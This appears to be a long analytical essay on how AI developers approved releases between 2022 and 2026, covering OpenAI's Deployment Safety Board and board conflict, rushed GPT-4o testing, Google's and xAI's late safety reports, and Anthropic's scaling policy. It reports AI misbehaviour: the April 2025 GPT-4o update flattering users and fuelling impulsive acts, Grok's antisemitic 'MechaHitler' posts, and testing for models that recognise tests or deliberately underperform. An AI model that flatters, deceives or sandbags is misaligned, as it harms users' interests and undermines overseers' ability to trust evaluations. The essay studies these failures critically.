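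Christiano argues that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In an approval process, the relevant behaviour is fairly easy to count: how often OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a release or asked for more safeguards, leadership disagreed, the Safety and Security Committee intervened, or Anthropic's officer withheld approval. Neither company's rules require it to publish these figures. Anthropic's annual reviewer could collect some of them when checking procedure, but the policy does not commit the company to publishing that review.

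## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: approvals under launch pressure, 2022 to 2025

A lawsuit, press reports and one detailed admission by OpenAI show how the company handled several approvals between 2022 and 2025. Its partner Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without a safety review that the two companies required. A former executive has testified that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave her a false reason for letting a later model skip the same review. In 2024, employees protested that OpenAI had left only a week to test GPT-4o. A year later, the company released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt the model was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users.

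The three cases had different faults. Microsoft ran its test in India without approval. OpenAI rushed the approval of GPT-4o, according to its employees, and it released the update after considering a warning and setting it aside. Stricter enforcement would have addressed the problem in India, and more time might have helped with GPT-4o in 2024. Neither would necessarily have stopped the update, because OpenAI already had the warning when it decided to release it.

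### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed AI systems before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which at the time ran the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India without the committee's clearance. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the company had not used GPT-4, which would have meant that there was nothing to approve. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used the model.

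OpenAI director Tasha McCauley learned by chance of "the breach" in India when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about it, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the breach. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the company more or less ignored the matter.

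What Altman knew is less certain. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the deployment at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Even on the account most favorable to Altman, an OpenAI director learned from a passing conversation that the company's partner had skipped a required review.

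The directors also had reason to doubt what Altman told them about the committee's decisions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In this account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

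If that is right, the committee was probably more than a formality, since it had approved only one of the three proposals. But the directors heard of its decisions from the executive they were supposed to supervise. A short written decision sent directly from the committee to the directors would have shown them that it had approved one proposal, not three. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in late 2023. Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that a new advisory group would review safety reports and send them to both the executives and the board.

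OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to probe and attack GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineering professor Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that, without safety measures, the model could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI therefore had useful evidence about the model, but the two companies did not control its use well enough to prevent a test that the committee had not cleared.

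The committee also had no settled method. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy because there is no clear-cut way to test their safety. She said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

### The directors dismiss Altman

In November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The deployment in India was one of the warning signs that led to the decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

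That was far from the only reason the four directors dismissed Altman. Toner said Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, until the directors could no longer believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner later testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

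The directors' complaints went back to the 2022 launch of ChatGPT, which Toner testified they learned of on social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs corroboration. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest and that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

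In Bovens's terms, the directors were a forum that could impose consequences, and they imposed the most severe one they had when they removed Altman. Staff and Microsoft pressed for his return, and he was back after a few days, while Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman but testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

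Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy response to a missing safety approval. If directors can only accept a chief executive's doubtful account or dismiss them, they will usually accept the account. The foundation's safety committee now has the power to stop a single release, which is easier to use.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the exemption from review

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was about whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review it. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave sworn video testimony that the court heard in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the committee. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

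Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but the complaint closely matches one about GPT-4 Turbo in a memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors before the dismissal. Even with the memo, the allegation rests largely on one witness, because Sutskever later said under oath that he had heard the story from Murati, had not spoken to the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had gone through the committee.

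Murati has some credibility as that witness because, according to Khaleej Times, she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. However, she now runs her own AI company. Altman's general denial covers her claim, but Ortutay and O'Brien report no specific answer from him about the committee.

An exemption could have been reasonable, because developers change their models constantly and cannot repeat a full review each time. They need a rule on how large a change must be to require a new review. But a person who can declare the review unnecessary has as much power over the release as the reviewers. A dated note from the lawyer giving reasons for the exemption would have let Murati check it herself at the time, and let the court judge the matter without choosing between two people's memories.

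### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to The Washington Post. Futurism's summary of the Post report says that employees protested, and it includes the quotation "We basically failed at the process." The Sun Journal reported that an OpenAI representative replied that the company's preparedness team had the full support of top executives. That support would matter if the team had asked for a delay, but it does not show that a week was enough.

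Automated tests may take only hours, but an unexpected result can take longer to investigate. If a worrying result arrives on the fifth day of a seven-day testing period, testers have two days to repeat the test, rule out a fault and try a new safeguard, while their colleagues prepare the launch. The testers will be tempted to call the result unrepresentative, and may not have time to check.

Outside experts spent six months on GPT-4, much longer than the testing of its successor took, though an outside team's work on a new generation of models is not directly comparable to the testing of a successor. Still, the shorter timetable may not have been an exception. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety testing and now allowed days.

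Jan Leike and Sutskever, who led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned in the month GPT-4o launched. Their resignations are weak evidence about the tests, since Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return.

How much the hurry mattered depends on whether OpenAI would have moved the date or released something else after a bad result. An approval after a week of tests can be sound if the company is willing to do either, while even a year of tests would be a formality if it is not.

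### The update that flattered users

The best-documented of these approvals is for an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The update was sycophantic, meaning that its responses aimed to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

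OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each, engineers first train a model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

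For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then had several ways to catch the problem before release.

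| Check | What it covers | What OpenAI reported about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff use the model and judge whether it behaves as intended | Some felt that it was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
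| Checks for frontier models | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards | No result mentioned |
| User trial | A small number of users try the model, and OpenAI studies their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI knew of the risk, since its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the approval process. OpenAI did test for deception and for hallucination, the invention of false information, but it used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

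Critics had raised a related danger that same month, when OpenAI gave persuasion and manipulation a lower priority in its safety rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought terms of service could deal with the risk, and pointed out that the risk is difficult to test for before release. Flattery and persuasion differ, but both can cause harm over many conversations, which a short test does not reproduce.

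### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The GPT-4o update had scored well, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and such ratings were also among the measures it used in user trials. A user who is told that their plan to leave a steady job is brilliant may press thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision six months later. Such ratings reward flattery during training and then count in the model's favour in the trial, so a good result could reflect the flattery that reviewers needed to detect.

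Hands-on testing was meant to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, so overruling the testers because those other checks looked good defeated much of its purpose.

OpenAI's choice was still understandable. The testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, or extended the trial while it built a test for sycophancy. A delay would have posed little safety risk, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

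### Withdrawal and explanation

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring how people used the model. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers.

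OpenAI gave the public its fullest explanation of the update only after withdrawing it. It had not actively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its first explanation after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' unease. The programmer Simon Willison called that explanation "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer review of 2 May and compared it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

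The review is unusually frank, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But OpenAI published it a week after the release, and only because the release had failed. If users had not complained, the public might never have learned that testers had doubts. Outsiders rarely hear about such doubts when nothing goes visibly wrong, so it is hard to know how often OpenAI overrules them.

### New rules for the next launch

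OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It would publish an explanation of known limitations with each update, however small.

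The commitment on blocking launches directly addresses the April mistake, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who decides whether it is serious enough. A future decision-maker could follow the new rule, consider the testers' doubts and still find them too vague to block a launch.

The April approval does better on the six questions than the Nimrod safety case, mainly because someone raised a doubt and OpenAI considered it before deciding. OpenAI had set some rules in advance for misuse, but apparently none for a conflict between testers and user ratings. It also did not identify any finding about the model's personality that would have led it to refuse approval. The testers were OpenAI's own staff, and the review does not establish whether they were independent of the launch. The review refers to the decision-makers only as "we",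 and it does not give the scores, the number of testers or the size of the user trial for a reader to check.

Outsiders tried to hold OpenAI to its promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared the company's public statements on sycophancy with its actions. Such a comparison can show whether OpenAI added a test or published better release notes, but not whether testers can now stop a launch. Outsiders would need an example of an update that OpenAI held back because testers objected, along with the scores that had favoured releasing it.

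## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: released before any safety report was published

In 2025, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a model before publishing a safety report on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, then published a short model card 22 days after the release and detailed test results 34 days after it. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its first model card some weeks later.

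A company that releases a model without a safety report may still have had reasons for approving it, since it may have tested the model carefully and been slow to write up the results. Google's later documents suggest that it did have reasons, but they don't show whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most dangerous abilities before releasing it. xAI gave outsiders less information by which to judge its approval of Grok 4.

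### An "experimental" release to hundreds of millions

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", according to TIME. The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to the newsletter Transformer. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said the company had tested the model before the release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

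A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation. She called the release "experimental" and said Google would offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a model card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

A trial release to a few thousand people is reasonable, because users find faults that a company's own testers miss and those faults do limited damage. But TIME notes that Google had already rolled out Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. A trial of that size exposes the public to much the same risk as a full launch, so calling the release a trial is a poor reason to publish the safety results later.

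The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, reported that the model broke Google's content policies slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in automated tests. It also said that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers the most severe dangers, such as helping someone attack a computer network, but gave none of the results and promised a separate report. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

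### What Google had promised in Seoul

Google and xAI had both made public promises about such reports. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them among 16 organisations that agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them. The signatories also promised to "provide public transparency" about this work and to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments and other outsiders. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, but they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

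The Seoul text sets no deadline for publication and does not define deployment, so Google could argue that a late report still met the commitment. That argument is weak because the exception for sensitive information does not justify delaying the rest of the report, and because a safety report is most useful to people who are still deciding whether to use the model.

It was harder for Google to claim that it had kept its promise about outsiders. In April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The longer card of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

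On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and signed by 63 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The letter accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which outsiders tested the model and when.

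Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. It also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. The institute's findings could have led Google to restrict or withdraw the model, but they could not have influenced the decision to approve it.

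In February 2025, OpenAI also released a tool, Deep Research, 22 days before publishing its safety report. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because of its proximity; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### The reasons Google gave later

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains the company's reasoning. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches one of these, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what it would be with 2024 AI tools.

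Google sets internal alert thresholds well below the critical levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level. Google can therefore approve a model based on tests of an earlier one. It concluded from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels.

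This is a better reason than the assumption behind the Nimrod safety case, because it rests on measurements and includes a margin. It also depends on abilities growing gradually between tests. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but did not reach the critical level. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 11 of 28 at graduate-student level and 4 of 12 at experienced-professional level.

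Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. It could no longer assume that the next version would stay below the critical level for hacking, so it repeated some of the hacking tests on the revised model it released in May. That model performed about the same as the March model, solving 13 of the 28 medium challenges and 4 of the 12 hard ones. Google relied on the March model's results for the other dangers.

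The cards do not make clear when Google ran the framework tests on the March model. The April card lists them among activities held "prior to release". The May card drops those words and describes the tests separately, though this may be only an editorial change. If Google ran the tests before release, it knew about the hacking alert when it released the model on 25 March and could have disclosed it in a paragraph. If it ran them afterwards, it approved the model based on Gemini 2.0's results and learned of the alert when the public already had access.

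Judged by the six questions, Google's approval looks better in its published documents than it did at launch. The framework predates the release and made reaching a critical level a ground for holding the model back or adding safeguards, although outsiders cannot check when the company set its alert thresholds. Evaluators outside the development team tested the model with questions they kept from the developers, but the model card reports no objection from anyone. The card attributes the release decision to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, without naming its members or giving an example of the council changing a release. Readers can check some of the scores, but not what outside testers found about chemical and biological dangers, because Google published only its own results.

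### Grok 4

Researchers at competing companies quickly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 with no system card. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that xAI had launched the model "without any documentation of their safety testing" and called this "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. He said he had hesitated to post because he works at a competitor.

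Anyone could check that Grok 4 had no model card, so that conflict of interest matters little on this point. Willison, who works for neither company, also noted the absence. "Reckless" is a stronger claim because it concerns how xAI made its decision, and the missing card cannot prove it.

xAI had a particular reason to publish its results. Not long before the launch, Grok had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had taken it offline. Willison thought the most likely cause was the system prompt, which told the chatbot to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A system card could have told customers whether xAI had tested Grok 4 for the same behaviour and what it had changed.

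xAI later published a model card and a Risk Management Framework. In Seoul it had promised a framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in early 2025, but the finished version came only after Grok 4. The framework used a test called MASK, which measures how readily a model lies under pressure. A numerical test gives outsiders something to check, but this one covers a narrow part of the risk, since a model could be truthful under pressure and still give an attacker accurate instructions.

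Publishing more would not have made Grok 4 safe. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent but that all the major developers still lacked robust safety strategies, according to Fortune (2025).

### Unpublished reasons and missing reasons

Laws now require some developers to publish their safety reasoning, but a document published after launch leaves doubt about what the company knew beforehand. By then the company has seen how the public reacted. It also has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe, because otherwise it would be admitting that it should not have released it. xAI's later model card, for example, does not prove that the company had the test results in July, when it released Grok 4.

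Internal records could settle the matter. Test logs would show when each test was run and on which version of the model, and minutes or a decision memo written before the launch would show which results the deciders had seen. Outside testers could confirm when they received access, and employees could testify about the meeting, as former OpenAI directors and executives did in Musk's lawsuit. Evidence that a bad result had delayed the launch, or that the deciders had agreed beforehand to stop at a certain score, would show that the approval was more than a formality. If nobody could produce any record from before the launch, it would be much more likely that the deciders had no considered reasons.

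The public evidence suggests that Google had reasons for approving Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not yet published them when it released the model. Google said within eight days of the release that it had tested the model, and it later published extensive results. But all this evidence comes from Google, and none of it shows which results the council had when it decided. For Grok 4, the missing model card is consistent with either a careful approval or no serious review.

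A developer that needs more time to prepare a public report could still remove much of this doubt with little effort. On launch day, it could give its decision memo to an outside assessor or publish a digital fingerprint of the memo, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the memo came out, readers could confirm that the company had written it before the launch, though they would still have to judge whether its reasons were good.

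### Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7

Google has since become much more forthcoming. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new flagship model on 30 September 2026. The first users were security specialists in a vetted group called the Fairwind Programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, and Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages and accompanies a 14-page model card, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

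| | First Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Fuller Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Gemini 4 Argon documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the public received it | 22 days after release | 34 days after release | October 2026, after the restricted release began |
| Who approved the release | A council, with no members named | The same council | Ethics and safety reviews, with no decider named in thezvi's summary of the card |
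| Grounds for approval | Few breaches of content policies | No critical capability level reached | Attack tests met the "required launch thresholds"; some capability thresholds not ruled out |

The report is closer to a safety case than either of the earlier cards. Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model includes its scope and key assumptions as well as its findings. The report also covers independent testing and the possibility that the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them.

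It is long but not easy to check. thezvi complained that he often could not tell what the scores meant, and that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Readers also learn little from the phrase "required launch thresholds" unless they know what the thresholds were and when Google set them.

When Google cannot rule out that Argon has a dangerous ability, it has to base its approval on safeguards. But Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that trusted defenders and Google's own teams receive the model without its restrictions on hacking. Tests of how well those restrictions resist attack do not measure the risk from these users. To justify approving their access, Google needs a different argument, about how it chooses them, monitors them and protects their accounts from theft.

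Hindustan Times reports that Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), scored 68 percent on a benchmark for repairing software vulnerabilities, the same as Argon. Repairing and exploiting a flaw are different tasks, but both require understanding how the software fails. Google started with vetted users partly because of Argon's hacking skills. If SpaceXAI offers a similarly skilled model to everyone at once, it needs to explain in its safety documents why that caution is unnecessary.

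## Claude: from fixed thresholds to published risk reports, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without establishing whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It applied the safeguards because its policy at the time called for them when results were doubtful. Nine months later, the company rewrote that policy. It dropped a promise to stop training or releasing models it could not make safe enough, and began to publish long reports on why it considers the risks of its models acceptable.

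Anthropic now publishes far more about its reasons for approving releases than it did in 2025, but fewer findings would oblige it to stop. Much therefore depends on what its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer choose to do when nothing obliges them to act. They have made at least one expensive decision of this kind, keeping Anthropic's strongest models from the general public for about four months in 2026.

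### Claude Opus 4 and the rule for doubtful results

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All the company's models had to meet ASL-2, which included training them to refuse harmful requests and securing them against most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

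One trigger for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic planned to compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Because the baseline was fixed at 2023, newer models from competitors could not make Claude's added risk look smaller. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

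Testers had to identify the most likely ways of causing harm and test the model for the skills each one required. They used versions without safety training, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do, and allowed for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to estimate informally how much better the model might do by the next round of tests.

Staff put all this into a capability report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. If the evidence did not show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and apply ASL-3. A second report then had to show that the safeguards worked. Before going ahead, the two officers had to send their decision and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

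This put the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case does. It was enough that the company could not convincingly rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, and nobody had to establish that it could.

Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which biological tests often fail to show whether a model's risk is high or low. By then its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. The company also supported a long trial involving real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such long studies finish.

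The rule suited this kind of evidence because doubt had drawbacks for the company. ASL-3 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, but also block harmless work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a public statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors use this to win customers. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen safeguards that bothered its users less.

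The rule was less definite about when the safeguards were good enough. Attackers had to be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help from the model, but Anthropic set no pass mark for the tests. It argued that a sensible pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor users and respond to attacks. The policy therefore specified in advance when the company needed ASL-3, but left the chief executive and the officer to judge whether the company had met that standard.

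### A footnote changed days before the release

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote about insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now also excluded any insider who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered, and only the footnote explained that this meant employees without such access.

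Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and that they would be more likely to do so by finding a general way around the safeguards than by stealing the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding those employees did not change the risk much.

The argument is partly reasonable, but the number of people who could steal the weights is a poor measure of the harm. A single employee who published them could give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall it.

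The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. The reason may be innocent, since people often find faults in a standard when they first apply it. But an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was fixing such faults or weakening a standard it was about to fail. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by saying whether its security also met the earlier wording.

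### The end of the pledge to pause

If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, version 2.2 allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, the company had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher measures, but they gave the people responsible for safeguards a strong argument in any dispute about a launch date.

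Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general duty. Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first covers what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining protection against chemical and biological misuse that is at least as good as ASL-3. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry as models become more dangerous, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

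Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its most demanding standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

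Anthropic added that it could have solved the problem quietly by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for not doing so, because readers can see an abandoned commitment more easily than a weakened one.

The argument about competitors is easier to dispute. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Outsiders might have been able to confirm that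 such an event had occurred, but the new policy removes the duty before it has happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise covers the case people worry about most, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

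After questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification gives an employee who wants a pause no commitment to cite.

Another advantage of fixed rules is that people can tell when a company breaks them. In October 2024 Anthropic reported where it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and those in one field had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that the risk was minimal in every case, and then loosened several of the rules. Loosening them may have been sensible, since a team that hurries to meet a three-month deadline may test badly. But when a policy requires an overall judgement instead,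 it is much harder for anyone to identify specific violations.

In autumn 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also criticised a separate compliance document for having no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. According to thezvi, Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

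This is their real disagreement. If Anthropic's main contribution to safety is the example it sets, a long pause might waste it. But a company that can do good only if it never falls behind has a reason to reject any pause that would put it behind, even a justified one.

### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic publishes risk reports in place of the old thresholds and their fixed consequences. For each type of catastrophe, a report must describe how it might happen, what the tests found, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also review safeguards that changed since the previous report, goals it missed, and some earlier decisions to use models internally, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

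That last duty is unusual and valuable. Most of the approvals described so far came under review only because of a lawsuit, an accident or a complaint.

Relying on marginal risk creates further duties. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead "partly" by comparing itself with others, it must describe the competitors, the role the comparison played, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to warn the public. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the comparison plays a major role. This is the trust's only direct veto, and it depends on management first concluding that the situation is serious, because Anthropic has little need for the comparison as long as it rates the risk as low in absolute terms.

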